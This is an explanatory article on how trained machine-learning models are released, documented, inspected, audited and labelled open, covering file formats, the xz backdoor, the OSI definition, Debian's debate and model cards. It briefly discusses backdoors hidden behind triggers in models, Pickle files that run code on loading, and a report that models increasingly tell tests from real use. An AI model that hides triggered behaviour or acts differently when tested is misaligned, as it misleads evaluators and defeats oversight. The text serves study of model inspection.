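# Documentation, inspection and peer review of trained machine learning models

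## What a trained model is and why it cannot be read like source code

A trained machine learning model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An optimisation process sets the weights by working through large amounts of data. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have billions of weights. Since 2023 many developers have let anyone download the weights of such models. People often call these releases "open source", a term borrowed from software whose published code anyone may read, change and pass on.

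People outside a project can read an open source program, follow its changes and rebuild it, but they can do little of this with a trained model's weights. To learn what a model does or how its developer made it, they rely on documents that describe the model, experiments with the weights and review by outside experts. How much these methods reveal depends on what a model is and which parts of it the developer publishes.

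### Two production chains

A programmer writes source code in a language that other programmers can read. A compiler then mechanically translates the source into machine instructions, which are the program the computer runs. The same source, compiler and settings should give the same program, and each piece of the program comes from a line that somebody wrote for a reason.

A developer gathers data and writes training code, which sets the model's weights. The code defines a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between, and starts its weights at random numbers. It then feeds the network a batch of data, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error. The step is w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where w is a weight, L is the error on the batch and η sets the size of the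 step. For a language model, the desired output is usually the next word or word fragment in a real text. The code repeats this process a great many times, on thousands of processors for the largest models.

Nobody chooses the value of any single weight. The training code contains no rules of grammar or chemistry, so whatever the model can do with either comes from the data. The "source" of a model is therefore spread over the data, the training code, the random choices (such as the starting values and the order of the data) and the computation that combined them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often announce a model as "open" when they have shared only its weights. People disagree about which parts a developer must share to call a model open, and the Open Source Initiative tried to settle the dispute with its Open Source AI Definition.

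### What a release contains

Qwen3-8B-Base is an ordinary example of a published model. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, publishes it on the hosting site Hugging Face. The repository takes up 16.4 gigabytes, nearly all of it in five weight files. Most of what a person can read is in the other, much smaller files.

The 729-byte configuration file gives the network's design (its type, the number of layers and their width). An inspector can use it to calculate how many weights there should be and to notice when two models share a design, which is a first clue to lineage (the models and data that went into a given model). The tokenizer files hold the rules for splitting text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and numbering them. Their vocabulary is plain text, so an inspector can look up which strings the developer treated as units and which tokens have a special role.

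A model trained for conversation also needs a chat template, which formats the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with control tokens to mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two chat models that were both trained from Mistral-7B but expect quite different control tokens. Either model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. An inspector who overlooks the template may therefore test behavior that users never see.

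Inference code contains the instructions that run the model. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) notes that Meta released such code along with the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023. Qwen's repository has none and relies on a shared software library. Inference code is ordinary source code that anyone can read, but it shows only how the network does its arithmetic, and the same code would run a safe model or a dangerous one of the same design.

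The licence sets out what users may legally do with the model and does not describe its behaviour. Developers are sometimes careless with it. The licence file in the repository for NVIDIA's *Minitron-8B-Base* is empty, and readers have to get the licence's name from a tag on the page. The last item is the model card, in which the developer describes the model's uses, test results, training data and limits. Only the card explains where the weights came from, and that explanation is the developer's own. Qwen's card is 2.94 kilobytes, less than a five-millionth of the release. The repository does not include the training data, the training code or the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from earlier in training).

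### Eight billion numbers

A model like this one has about eight billion weights. Each takes two bytes, so the file is about 16 gigabytes. Someone who read one weight every second without stopping would need roughly 250 years to finish it.

A trained model is harder to read than source code mainly because a single weight, such as 0.0173, means nothing apart from the others, whereas a reader can work out what a line of source code means from the line and the names in it. Models are also too large for one person to read, but so are large software projects. Suppose a small network computes W₂σ(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. Shuffling the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ to match can move most of the numbers in the file, yet the network still computes exactly the same function. With 1,000 units in the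 middle layer, there are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 such shufflings.

### What is left of the usual checks

People can check open source software because they can read the source, compare versions line by line, test the parts separately and rebuild the program. Reading a trained model's weights, by contrast, is a research field. Its methods find some structure in a network's internal activity, but they are far from producing a text that someone could read through. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from over 100 experts. They judged in February 2026 that these methods were not commonly used to evaluate models and were not known to be competitive with other evaluation methods. They also reported significant disagreement among experts about how promising the methods are.

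Line-by-line comparison works for a model's small files but not for its large ones. Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, a record of one change to another Qwen model's repository, shows the configuration as 28 readable lines. It shows each of the four multi-gigabyte weight files as a three-line pointer that gives little more than the file's size and a fingerprint of its contents. An inspector can download two versions of the weights and subtract one from the other, but after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) the result is typically billions of small differences with no comments to explain them. The subtraction still shows which layers changed most, and a close match suggests that one model descends from the other. Bengio and colleagues list inferring a model's heritage among the problems that researchers are working on.

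A programmer can test a single function by feeding it inputs and comparing the results with what it should return. An inspector can test the tokenizer and the inference code this way. An inspector can also run a single layer of the network alone, but nobody has written down what that layer should return, so there is nothing to compare its output with. That leaves tests of the whole model, which can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The other Qwen model has a vocabulary of more than 151,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹ different inputs of just ten tokens. This matters most when somebody has planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. An inspector who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance.

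Rebuilding is the strongest check that software offers. If several people compile the published source independently and all get the same file, they know that the program came from that source and nothing else. Outsiders cannot do this for most published models because they lack the training code and data, which Özcan and colleagues note are needed to reproduce a model from scratch. Even when a developer publishes both, cost is an obstacle. Bengio and colleagues put the development of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. An outsider who paid for the computation would probably still not get an identical file. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and parallel processors do not always keep to one order. These differences grow over a long training run. A developer can suppress much of this variation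 by fixing the random choices and forcing the order of operations, usually at some loss of speed. Otherwise, a rebuild can show at most that the published code and data produce a model with similar test results, which would not expose a small planted behaviour in the original.

### Checks on the file itself

Other checks examine the weight file as a computer file. They work well, but people can easily expect too much of them.

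For years the usual way to save a model was Pickle, a general format of the programming language Python. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, explain its danger by dividing formats into data-based and code-based ones. A data-based file holds values in a fixed layout, whereas a Pickle file is code-based and holds small instructions for rebuilding an object. The computer carries out these instructions as it loads the file, and they can import and call functions from elsewhere on the machine. In the simplest attack, the file imports the function that runs operating system commands and calls it with the attacker's command, so the victim only has to open the model. Attackers have used this in practice. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that one scanning project found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts.

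The safetensors format, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, leaves out the instructions. A file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header, which is structured text in JSON format, and then raw numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that loading the file cannot run an attacker's code because the file has no executable content. The loading software could still have had flaws, so EleutherAI, a research group, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine it in 2023. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists ten findings, including thin testing against hostile inputs and a tool for converting old models that was open to code execution, presumably because it has to open the old file first. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, none of the findings was a critical flaw that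 would let a safetensors file run code. The reviewers could reach such a verdict because the loader is source code, but they had no comparable way to examine the numbers it loads.

The older Pickle format is still in use. Qin and colleagues found Pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories that developers had created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. *PickleBall* (2025) adds that developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the Pickle copy beside it. Hosting sites scan models for malicious code, with mixed results. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests, the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. They also found a route through Pickle's import system that existing scanners could not follow properly. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.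 Safetensors does not remove every risk, because some models come with their own inference code, which runs on loading if the user allows it.

Hashes and signatures identify a model file but give no information about the model's behaviour. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash. A signature adds the publisher's cryptographic confirmation, so that users can check who released the file. Both are useful. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises users to rely on signed changes and on publishers they trust, and a matching hash proves that two laboratories tested the same weights. But shuffling the units of a layer, as above, changes the hash without changing the behaviour, and a backdoored model has a valid hash and can be signed by its developer like any other. The "Safe" label that Hugging Face shows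 beside files has a similarly narrow meaning, and NVIDIA's empty licence file has one.

### Published code often goes unread

Open source software is less well checked than all this suggests. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), somebody planted a backdoor in 2024 in xz, a compression library that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used. A backdoor here is a hidden way into a computer. The attacker had first spent a long time as a helpful contributor. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) describes a later phase of the campaign, in May and June 2022, when the project received messages pressing it to take on more maintainers. It finds malicious code in only eight of the attacker's recorded changes, and the rest looked like normal work.

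The first compromised version of xz was released on 24 February 2024 and was public for 34 days before Freund raised the alarm. Freund had not been reviewing the code, but reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) noticing that remote logins used too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. Most of the attack was in binary files disguised as test data, and the line that triggered it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Security warning about xz library compromise* partly blamed the packaged release, which outsiders could not easily regenerate from the source.

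The case is evidence that published code has not necessarily been inspected. It is weaker evidence that readable source makes no difference, because the attacker had to put the payload where there was no source to read. Readable source also helped quickly once someone suspected a problem. Less than 15 hours after Freund's message, Funk (2024) replied with a line-by-line comparison between the altered build script and the original from which the attacker had copied it. Someone who suspects that a model has a planted behaviour usually has no clean original to compare it with, and has no lines to point to.

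In one respect, though, a neural network is easier to study than a running program. Anyone who holds the weights can record every internal value while the model runs, repeat the same input under the same conditions, and change one value to see how the output changes. The xz backdoor checked its environment and did not activate under certain debugging tools. A weight file contains no instructions for detecting a debugger, and recording the arithmetic does not alter it. However, a model can still pick up on signs of testing in its input. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a recognisable test may produce unrepresentative behaviour even when the recording is complete. The recorded values are also hard to interpret. Freund could find where a run with the active backdoor diverged from a normal run, then read the instructions there.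 A researcher who has the trigger can find the same kind of divergence in a network's activity, but will see several thousand numbers there instead of readable instructions.

### Degrees of release and of access

These experiments all require the weights, and the developer decides whether outsiders have them. Bengio and colleagues arrange the developer's options in seven steps. The examples in the table are theirs, except for OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. An API is an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model.

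| Degree of release | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also train the model further, through the developer's service | GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download, run, study and alter the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
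| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer made the model, within the licence | BLOOM |
| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use | OLMo |

A developer cannot undo the release of open weights. A hosting site can delete its copy, but anyone who has downloaded the model keeps theirs. Bengio and colleagues treat this mainly as a risk, because users can strip out safeguards and the developer cannot force a correction on them. It is an advantage for inspection, because the developer can change a hosted model between tests but not a downloaded copy.

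A developer may give a chosen reviewer private access to a model, separate from any public release. With black-box access, the reviewer can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the reviewer can also examine the weights and internal activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, also requires access to the training data for white-box access, so downloading an open-weight model does not meet its standard. It defines an intermediate grey-box level, where the reviewer sees, for example, the model's intermediate reasoning or the raw scores behind its choice of each token. A reviewer of a closed model can have better access than the public has to an open one, because the developer may supply checkpoint histories, internal test logs, interviews with staff or a version of the model without safeguards.

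### Three kinds of outside review

Journal review is the oldest form of peer review. A developer submits a paper, and an editor chooses independent experts to judge whether the evidence supports the claims and ask for changes or further data. The editor then decides whether to publish it. The reviewers assess the paper. They do not normally repeat a training run, and they may never use the model.

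In a methodology review, outsiders examine how a developer tested a model, without repeating the tests. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It read a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of test runs, asked the researchers questions and made recommendations. OpenAI defined which recommendations would be in scope. METR takes its name for this kind of work from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that classes both methodological reviews and replication testing as "confirmatory". Confirmatory work checks the developer's own assessment, so if the developer never tested for some danger, a reviewer can point out the gap but cannot supply the missing result.

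An audit measures a model or a developer against a standard fixed in advance, either the developer's own claims or an outside requirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the upper levels, the auditor must rule out deception as well as error and confirm that the company has left out no relevant system or training run. Audits of this kind were still largely a plan at the start of 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether companies keep to their own safety frameworks. An audit is also less useful when the standard is weak. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that there is little value in verifying a company's claim merely to have thought about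 safety before a release.

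## The Open Source AI Definition and the dispute over a model's source

*The Open Source Definition* (2006), by the non-profit Open Source Initiative (OSI), sets the usual test of whether software is open. A program passes only if its developer supplies the source code, which must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Deliberately obscured code and intermediate forms, such as the output of a translator, do not count. The OSI derived these rules from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system.

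The test works for software because programmers use the same source code to study a program, modify it and rebuild it. No single form of a model serves all three purposes. Someone can fine-tune a model's weights to change its writing style without seeing the original data, but they need the data and the training code to find out where a behavior came from or to rebuild the model without it.

Readers of the Linux news site LWN argued about this in *Back to basics* (2025). One, danielthompson, thought that the preferred form for modifying a model depends on the change. To remove misogyny from a model, he or she thought, a developer would do better to filter the training data and retrain than to train the finished weights further, but further training might be enough if some group is merely under-represented. Another, farnz, thought that researchers may one day be able to make any change directly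 in the weights, which would weaken the case for treating the data as source. A third, pabs, argued that free software is meant to put recipients in nearly the same position as the author, which is impossible without the training data. A fourth, interalia, replied that the "preferred form" clause exists to stop developers from passing off obscured code as source, and that developers who withhold their data are not trying to do that.

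### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet the definition, an AI system must be released in a way that gives everyone four freedoms: to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works and inspect its components, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. The same conditions apply whether a developer calls the release a system, a model or a set of weights, so publishing weights alone is not enough for them to qualify as "open source weights".

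To exercise these freedoms, people need the preferred form for modification, which the OSI divides into code, parameters and "data information". The developer must publish the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered and processed the data, under OSI-approved licences. The weights must come with OSI-approved terms. The definition uses the looser word "terms" because courts have yet to settle whether copyright covers weights. Intermediate checkpoints are optional. The data information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The definition does not specify how similar two systems must be to count as equivalent.

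The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes, with a different duty for each:

- Open data, which anyone may copy, change and pass on. The developer must share it.
- Public data, which anyone can inspect for as long as it stays available. The developer must state where to get it.
- Obtainable data, which others can get from a third party, perhaps for a fee. The developer must again state where.
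- Unshareable data, such as personal medical records. The developer may withhold it but must describe in detail what it is, how the developer collected it and what its characteristics are.

The definition is less strict than these answers. It requires developers to list public data and its location, but does not explicitly require them to publish the open data they used. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that the definition does not require developers to make training data available. Neither the definition nor the answers give a firm test for "unshareable" data. The answers refer to "explainable reasons" and give personal information as the example. They also count all legally shareable data as part of the preferred form, so a wish to protect a trade secret should not qualify. But the OSI does not review individual AI systems, so it does not check whether developers apply the term correctly.

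Volunteers tested the definition on existing models before its release. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. The OSI describes these results as part of the drafting process, not as certifications.

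### Is the training data the source?

The label has some legal effect, since the EU AI Act exempts certain open models from part of its documentation duties. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) called the OSI's definition terrible because it allows secret training data. Schneier argues that training data programs a neural network and is therefore its source code, and that a release without the data should be called "open weights". Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, replied in the comments that the definition does not allow secret data, because a developer must release everything it can legally share. The OSI's answers include this rule, but the definition's wording does not clearly contain it.

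In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, Marcus gives examples of what people cannot do with weights alone. A developer who suspects that a model would be safer without its Reddit data cannot remove the data and retrain. A scientist cannot check whether a benchmark's answers were in the training data, and a regulator cannot search that data for instructions relevant to bioweapons.

The OSI answers that training data is not source code, because people do not program a model as they program the Linux kernel, and even a model's creators struggle to repeat its training exactly. The volunteers who helped draft the definition also judged that the training and data-processing code is more important than the data when modifying a system. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* supports the definition on the related ground that models have no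 human-written form.

This is a good answer for modification, because most people who modify a model start from the weights. It is a weak answer for study, which is one of the OSI's own four freedoms. The OSI accepts that training data is important for studying a model, and it criticizes open-weight releases on the grounds that outsiders cannot fully assess the quality or diversity of data they know little about. A good description of the data would help, but outsiders would have to take it on trust.

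The OSI also has practical reasons for not requiring developers to release training data, starting with privacy. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, so if the definition required the data, no model trained on those records could be open source. The OSI suggests that another hospital could use a detailed description to assemble records with the same structure and train its own version. That would produce a useful but different model, and if the first hospital's records contained an error or a planted pattern, the second hospital would probably not reproduce or discover it. Outsiders also have particular reason to want to check medical data. Pappacoda (2025), in *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)*, quotes Arian Ott on a model that identified an unknown biomarker for cancer, a finding that researchers could not have verified without the underlying dataset. Privacy is a sound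 reason to withhold records, and Schneier concedes that the OSI has a point about it, but a model can be valuable, and its data legitimately private, without the model being open source.

Copyright can also prevent developers from publishing training data. Some laws allow a developer to train on a text but not to redistribute it, and works in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. An article on All Things Open warns that requiring publication could force developers to break copyright law and confine open models to smaller datasets. Publishing a list of sources avoids much of this problem. Outsiders can use the list to study what went into the model and to collect the public data themselves until the links stop working, a risk the OSI acknowledges. Copyright is a much weaker reason to withhold the list. In the LWN discussion, pabs suspected that developers who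 withhold it usually want to conceal illegal copying or hold back competitors.

Few outsiders can afford to retrain a large model, so having its data does little at present to help them rebuild it. One commenter under Schneier's post raised this issue by asking how useful open source is to people who cannot run the compiler. Outsiders can still study the data, because searching a dataset for a benchmark question or a suspicious phrase takes far less computation than training on it. Retraining also becomes cheaper with time. Pappacoda cites the llm.c project, in which Andrej Karpathy reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in about 90 minutes for about $20.

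### Guix and Debian decide what to ship

Free software distributions have to take a position in this dispute because they decide which files to include. Contributors to GNU Guix, a distribution that tries to build its packages from source, discussed model weights in April 2023. Nathan Dehnel was uneasy about including models without their training data because someone could hide a backdoor in them. Tournier (2023), in *Guidelines for pre-trained ML model weight binaries*, replied that retraining was the wrong remedy because it takes a high level of expertise and, if the new weights behave differently, it is hard to tell bias in the original from a mistake by either party. Tournier wanted machine learning researchers to standardise formal methods for verifying that nobody had biased the training. Until then, packagers would have to trust whoever trained the model, as they already trust the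 people who assemble reference genomes, which contain known errors.

Debian came closer to a formal rule. Software in the "main" section of its archive must satisfy the Debian Free Software Guidelines, while the "non-free" section holds material that falls short of them but that Debian may legally distribute. Zhou (2025), in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, asked the project to exclude from main any model that carries a free licence but lacks its original training data or training program. The proposal left open whether non-free could accept such models. It is stricter than the OSI's definition, because a well-described medical model trained on private records could meet that definition and still be excluded from main.

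Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records that eight developers seconded the proposal. In an appendix that Debian published, Zhou acknowledged that almost no existing model that is useful enough could enter main. But Debian and the thousands of servers that copy its archive would not have to handle packages of ten gigabytes or more.

Russ Allbery (2025), a Debian developer, argued against treating weights as source in a message to the project's mailing list. Allbery wrote that source code should let people audit software and see how its author constructed it. Weights are enough for some modifications, but they do not show how the developer labelled the data or made other choices. Allbery also expects companies to train models to favour their own products. Outsiders with the training data could at least look for such tampering and, for smaller models, rebuild without it, whereas those without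 the data would have to reverse-engineer the weights. Allbery does not expect the search to be easy, and the xz backdoor showed that people can overlook tampering in a public project.

Allbery's remaining objection concerns consent and applies even where training is lawful. Allbery thinks training a classifier to recognise cats in photographs is probably fair use. But if the photographers have not agreed to free redistribution, nobody can publish the labelled pictures as free software, so the classifier has no free source. Allbery would apply the same rule to a developer who had thrown the data away.

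Debian had been shipping a model of this kind for more than 20 years. Its backgammon program, gnubg, entered the archive in 2001 and includes neural network weights. Pappacoda quotes Allbery, a former maintainer of the package, who admitted giving the matter little thought at the time. Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025 (*withdrawing Proposal A*, 2025), partly because nobody knew how many other packages contained something similar and partly because members had had too little time to prepare alternatives. Zhou planned to scan the archive for weight files and for text files with more than 1,000 numbers, then have people check the results.

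Zhou also had in mind a demonstration that would plant a backdoor in a toy neural network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, using only software and data already in main. People who regard weights as the preferred form for modification could then try to repair the network by changing its matrices. They might fairly reply that they would fine-tune the network instead of editing numbers by hand, but they would still need a way to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

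In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on eight proposals about contributors' use of AI tools (*General Resolution*, 2026). The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits such tools and holds contributors responsible for what they submit. It does not settle whether a model without its training data counts as free software. Even under a strict rule, size would limit what Debian could do. Pappacoda compares GPT-2's original 40-gigabyte dataset with Debian's largest package, at one gigabyte, and concludes that language models are currently too large for Debian to retrain. Debian may be able to retrain smaller models of other kinds.

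### Grading a release by its parts

The OSI's yes-or-no label has not ended the dispute. OpenUK, an industry body, says in its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) that the definition did not gain support and that people moved from the term "open source" to "open weight". It thinks measuring a release's components separately is probably the better approach. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) had already proposed such a system in *The Model Openness Framework*, which the Linux Foundation's Generative AI Commons maintains. The framework lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. The last column below follows *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a presentation of the framework's online tool.

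| Class | What the developer must publish | What outsiders can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Network design, final weights, technical report, test results, model card and data card (a summary of the dataset) | Use, fine-tune and redistribute the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the training, inference and test code, and the test data | Understand the training process and check test claims |
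| I, Open Science | Also the training data, the code that processed it, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper | Audit the process from end to end and build a similar model |

White and colleagues separate completeness, meaning how many components a developer publishes, from openness, meaning whether each component has an open licence. Only completeness comes in degrees, and a component with a restrictive licence does not count at all. Many releases would fail the licence requirement. They cite a finding that 64.67% of models and 72.13% of datasets on Hugging Face had no licence. They make an exception for training data, which a Class I developer may publish under any licence or none. Outsiders could inspect such data but might have no right to reuse it. Le Hors's presentation omits this exception and requires an open licence for every component.

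The OSI's definition does not match any one of the framework's classes. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) found 11 of the framework's components in the OSI's draft. In the final version, developers must publish their data-processing code, which the framework requires only in Class I, but they may omit intermediate checkpoints and some or all of the training data. Buyers and researchers learn more from the framework than from a single label because they can see which components are missing. The framework is no better enforced, though, because it relies on developers to classify their own models and on others to dispute false claims.

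The Openness Index from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, uses points instead of classes. It scores the availability and licensing of a model's weights, its pre-training and post-training data, and its methodology. No model in the first round received the full score.

### Classifying one release

Qwen3-8B-Base, whose files the previous section examined, shows how far the standards diverge. Besides those files, Qwen publishes a technical report that gives test results and describes the training data in general terms. Qwen withholds the training data, the list of data sources, the data-processing code, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints. It releases the model under Apache 2.0, a licence the OSI approves.

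| Standard | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | No training code and no detailed data information | Not open source AI |
| Schneier's test | No training data | Open weights |
| Zhou's proposal for Debian | A free licence, but no training data or training program | Not allowed in main |
| Model Openness Framework | No training code, and no separate data card | Class III at most |

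Even Class III is doubtful. The framework lets developers combine documents, so the classification depends on whether the report's general remarks about data can serve as a data card.

A release that includes data is harder to classify. *Open-Source Speed Demon* describes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from 2026 whose weights and datasets are free to download under a licence that permits commercial use. Marcus calls NVIDIA's Nemotron a true open source model. To confirm that under the OSI's definition, an inspector would have to find the complete training code and check that the licence allows use for any purpose, not just commercial use. Class I would also require the data-processing code and intermediate checkpoints. The inspector would then have to check whether the published datasets account for all 25 trillion training tokens and, if not, whether NVIDIA has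 described the rest.

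## Model cards, from the 2018 proposal to Hugging Face

Many developers who keep their training data and code private still publish a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page record of what it is for and how well it works, much as makers of electronic components publish test results for their parts. They were responding to failures that came to light only after companies had put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she later showed with other researchers that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. The documents that came with models at the time, if there were any, gave buyers very little information about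 such errors.

### Nine sections and two examples

Mitchell and colleagues divided the card into nine sections and filled them in for a model that detects smiles in photographs and for the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic.

| Section | What the developer states | Smile detector | Toxicity classifier |
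|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model, when, which version and type | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 | Jigsaw, 2017 |
| Intended use | Uses, users and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos, cartoon effects, descriptions for blind people; not for judging emotion | Helping moderators and commenters; not for fully automated moderation |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect results | Gender and age group | Terms for sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
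| Metrics | Which measures of performance, and why | Four error rates | How well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested on | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos | Artificial sentences with identity terms swapped in |
| Training data | What the model learned from, as far as the developer can say | Another part of CelebA | Proprietary; online comments with crowdsourced labels |
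| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Errors by gender, age and both | Results by identity term, for versions 1 and 5 |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and safeguards | Faces of public figures only | Ignores users' histories, for privacy |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No results by race or skin type | Test sentences cover few kinds of comment |

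In the factors section, the developer lists everything that might plausibly change the model's performance, then lists the factors actually tested, and explains any difference. For the smile detector, the first list includes race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity, but the second has only gender and age, because CelebA has no labels for the rest. Someone who wants to use the detector on badly lit photographs can see that nobody has measured its performance on them.

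Developers have much more freedom in the section on training data. Mitchell and colleagues wanted test data to be public so that others could use it, but they accepted that training data might be proprietary and in that case asked only for basic details, such as how the data divides between groups. The toxicity card uses this exception. A developer can therefore follow the 2018 format and still withhold the data that Schneier and others regard as a model's source.

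Mitchell and colleagues report four error rates for their smile detector. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the same for its "not smiling" labels. They recommend reporting all the rates because people may disagree about which error is worse. In surveillance, for example, the operators mainly want few misses, while the people being watched mainly want few false alarms. Many of the older men the detector labelled as smiling were not, which gave them a much higher false discovery rate than other groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. The researchers concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out "fun moments" but might not suit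 a diverse audience.

Mitchell and colleagues tested Perspective's toxicity classifier with sentence templates, changing only the identity term so that any difference in results came from that term. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some users had already noticed. The Perspective team then worked on the problem, and version 5 gave much more even results. A card for version 1 would have been badly out of date by then, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with each release.

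### How an average hides a group

Overall accuracy is an average in which large groups count for more than small ones. Suppose a model is right for 95% of 10,000 users and wrong for the other 500. If 1,000 of the users belong to a group for which the model is only 80% accurate, that group has 200 of the errors. The other 9,000 users have the remaining 300, so the model is 96.7% accurate for them. Members of the smaller group are six times as likely to get a wrong answer, and a developer who publishes only the 95% does not disclose this. Overall accuracy would also be 95% if all 500 errors fell on the smaller group, for which the model would then be 50% accurate.

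Results for one factor at a time can also mislead. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of young men, older men, young women and older women, and a model's accuracies for them are 99%, 91%, 91% and 99% respectively. Men and women both average 95%, and so do young and older people, although the model makes nine times as many errors on older men and young women as on the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for "intersectional" results, which combine factors. Their example is a failed lawsuit of 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, but overlooked that the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men.

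Breaking down results by group makes them less precise, because each group has fewer examples than the full test set. If 100 of the 1,000 images in a test set show members of a group, a measured accuracy of 80% for that group has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. With only ten images, the margin is about 25 points, and the result is nearly useless. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to publish these margins. Someone also has to decide who belongs to which group. For CelebA, annotators judged gender and age from people's appearance, and gender had only two values. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people choose for themselves or, failing that, labels that the developer clearly marks as other people's perceptions.

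"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. It says that cards are unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and it also recommends outside audits and adversarial testing.

### What developers wrote by 2022

Hugging Face adopted the format, and Mitchell later worked there. On its site, a card is a text file with a header of machine-readable details such as the licence. Developers can leave out whole sections. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of the site's 74,970 model repositories, or 42.8%, had a card as of 1 October 2022. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most models without a card had few downloads.

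Liang and colleagues searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they had made a model far more often than how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The figures were usually for the whole test set, so breakdowns by group, the main point of the 2018 proposal, were rare.

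A model card can have an environmental section even if its developer never thought about emissions. Of the 639 such sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 matched the standard text of two tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. These sections are still useful, because the tools record carbon emissions that a developer might not have measured.

### An experiment with 42 cards

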